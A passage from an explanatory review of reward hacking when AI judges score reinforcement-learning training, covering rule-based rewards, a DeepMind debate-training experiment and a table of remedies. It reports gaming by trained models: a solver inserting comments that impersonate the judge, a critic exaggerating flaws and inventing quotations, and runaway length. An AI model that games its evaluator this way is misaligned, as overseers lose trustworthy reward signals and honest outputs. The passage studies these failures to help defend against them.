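Feng and colleagues report that training with the GPT-5 judge produced outputs about 30% longer than training partly on rule-based rewards. The lengths they publish imply a larger difference. With the GPT-5 judge, outputs were 48% longer than RLAR's for Qwen and 43% longer for the Llama model. These outputs were also more than twice as long as those from training with the hand-chosen scorers.

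RLAR also took less compute than training with GPT-5 as the judge. It used 24 million GPT-5 tokens instead of 120 million, and 72 GPU hours instead of 288. It did slightly better on tasks with an answer key and worse on chat. But GPT-5 both trained and graded the chat winner, so part of that gap may reflect GPT-5's preferences.

Scoring by rules can also fail. With hand-chosen scorers, the Llama model's score on school mathematics fell from 60.5 to 42.4. Chat has no answer to check, so even RLAR used downloaded reward models for it, each of which may overrate some qualities. When a conversation has a checkable result, as in He and colleagues' hidden-role games, scoring by a rule removes the influence of the judge's preferences, but the agents could again develop a private code.

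### Debate training

Google DeepMind's debate experiment keeps the judge but gives it help. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. They used the correct answers to measure progress but not in the judge-based training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was weaker than the model being trained and stayed frozen.

In the baseline, the model acts as a solver and writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and responds before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. Both roles can reason privately at any length, but the judge sees only their visible text. Training on both roles updates the same set of parameters. After training,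 developers would use only the solver's first answer, so the critic's only purpose is to make the reward more accurate.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers put the probability that debate was truly better at 99.9%, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

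The difference after the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. Accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps with the critic than with the judge alone, where it fell while the reward kept rising.

In the baseline, the solver began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, the solver didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

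The critic developed an evaluator-pleasing style of its own, aggressive rather than polite. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. It rarely did so later, because its reward rose only when the solver lost. Some of its criticisms identified skipped steps, but in others it quibbled over the wording of the problem or used bold type and capitals to insist that the solution had a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw. With a weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution.

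With no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. The DeepMind researchers limited its visible output to between 50 and 150 words, which kept training stable but can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training without a similar restriction will probably result in a hacked judge.

Several variations failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. A critic that didn't learn along with the solver gave no improvement. A critic trained with an answer key could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Giving the solver an extra turn to reply helped only when the judge was weak.

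*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) suggests that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checks its claims. Elasky tested five pairings on code and logic problems, without training any of the models. Debate helped in three, and both conditions held in those. In the other two, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

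Nobody has yet shown that debate training works for social dialogue. The DeepMind researchers leave tasks without an answer key to future work, and warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on such tasks. A critic could point out that Donovan's thanks added nothing to his argument. But it would get the same reward for persuading the judge that a sincere thank-you was manipulative, and the judge would have no calculation to check.

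### What each remedy needs and leaves open

| Remedy | What it needs | Cost | Exploit it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A copy of the starting model | Holds back improvement as well as drift | Habits the starting model already has |
| Human text | Human dialogue of the same kind | Up to 3.6 BLEU points in translation, and a late collapse | Habits the judge rewards strongly |
| Seeded iterated learning | Repeated rounds of imitation | A poorer fit to human text | Regular habits, such as a stock opening (predicted) |
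| Multitask training | Tasks with conflicting demands | More training in total | Habits the judge rewards in every task (predicted) |
| Length control | A target length or a price per token | 15 points of factual accuracy in one study | Overconfidence and short stock phrases |
| Several judges | Extra judge calls for every reply | Computing time, and sometimes a lower score than the best judge alone | Biases the judges share |
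| Refreshed judge | New human ratings | About $1,000 per 200 conversations | Anything the agent finds between updates |
| Rule-based reward | A checkable outcome | Less computing than a GPT-5 judge in RLAR | Wording that the rule ignores |
| Debate training | A critic that learns too | Slower training, with half of each batch spent on the critic | The critic's own exaggeration |

If a task has a checkable outcome, developers can base most of the reward on a rule and use human text to keep the wording natural. A conversation like Donovan and Noah's has no such outcome, so human dialogue is the only item in the second column that shows the agent how people talk. Developers with neither a checkable outcome nor human dialogue can only adjust the judge, and even a panel of judges may share a preference for excess politeness, such as another thank-you from Donovan.
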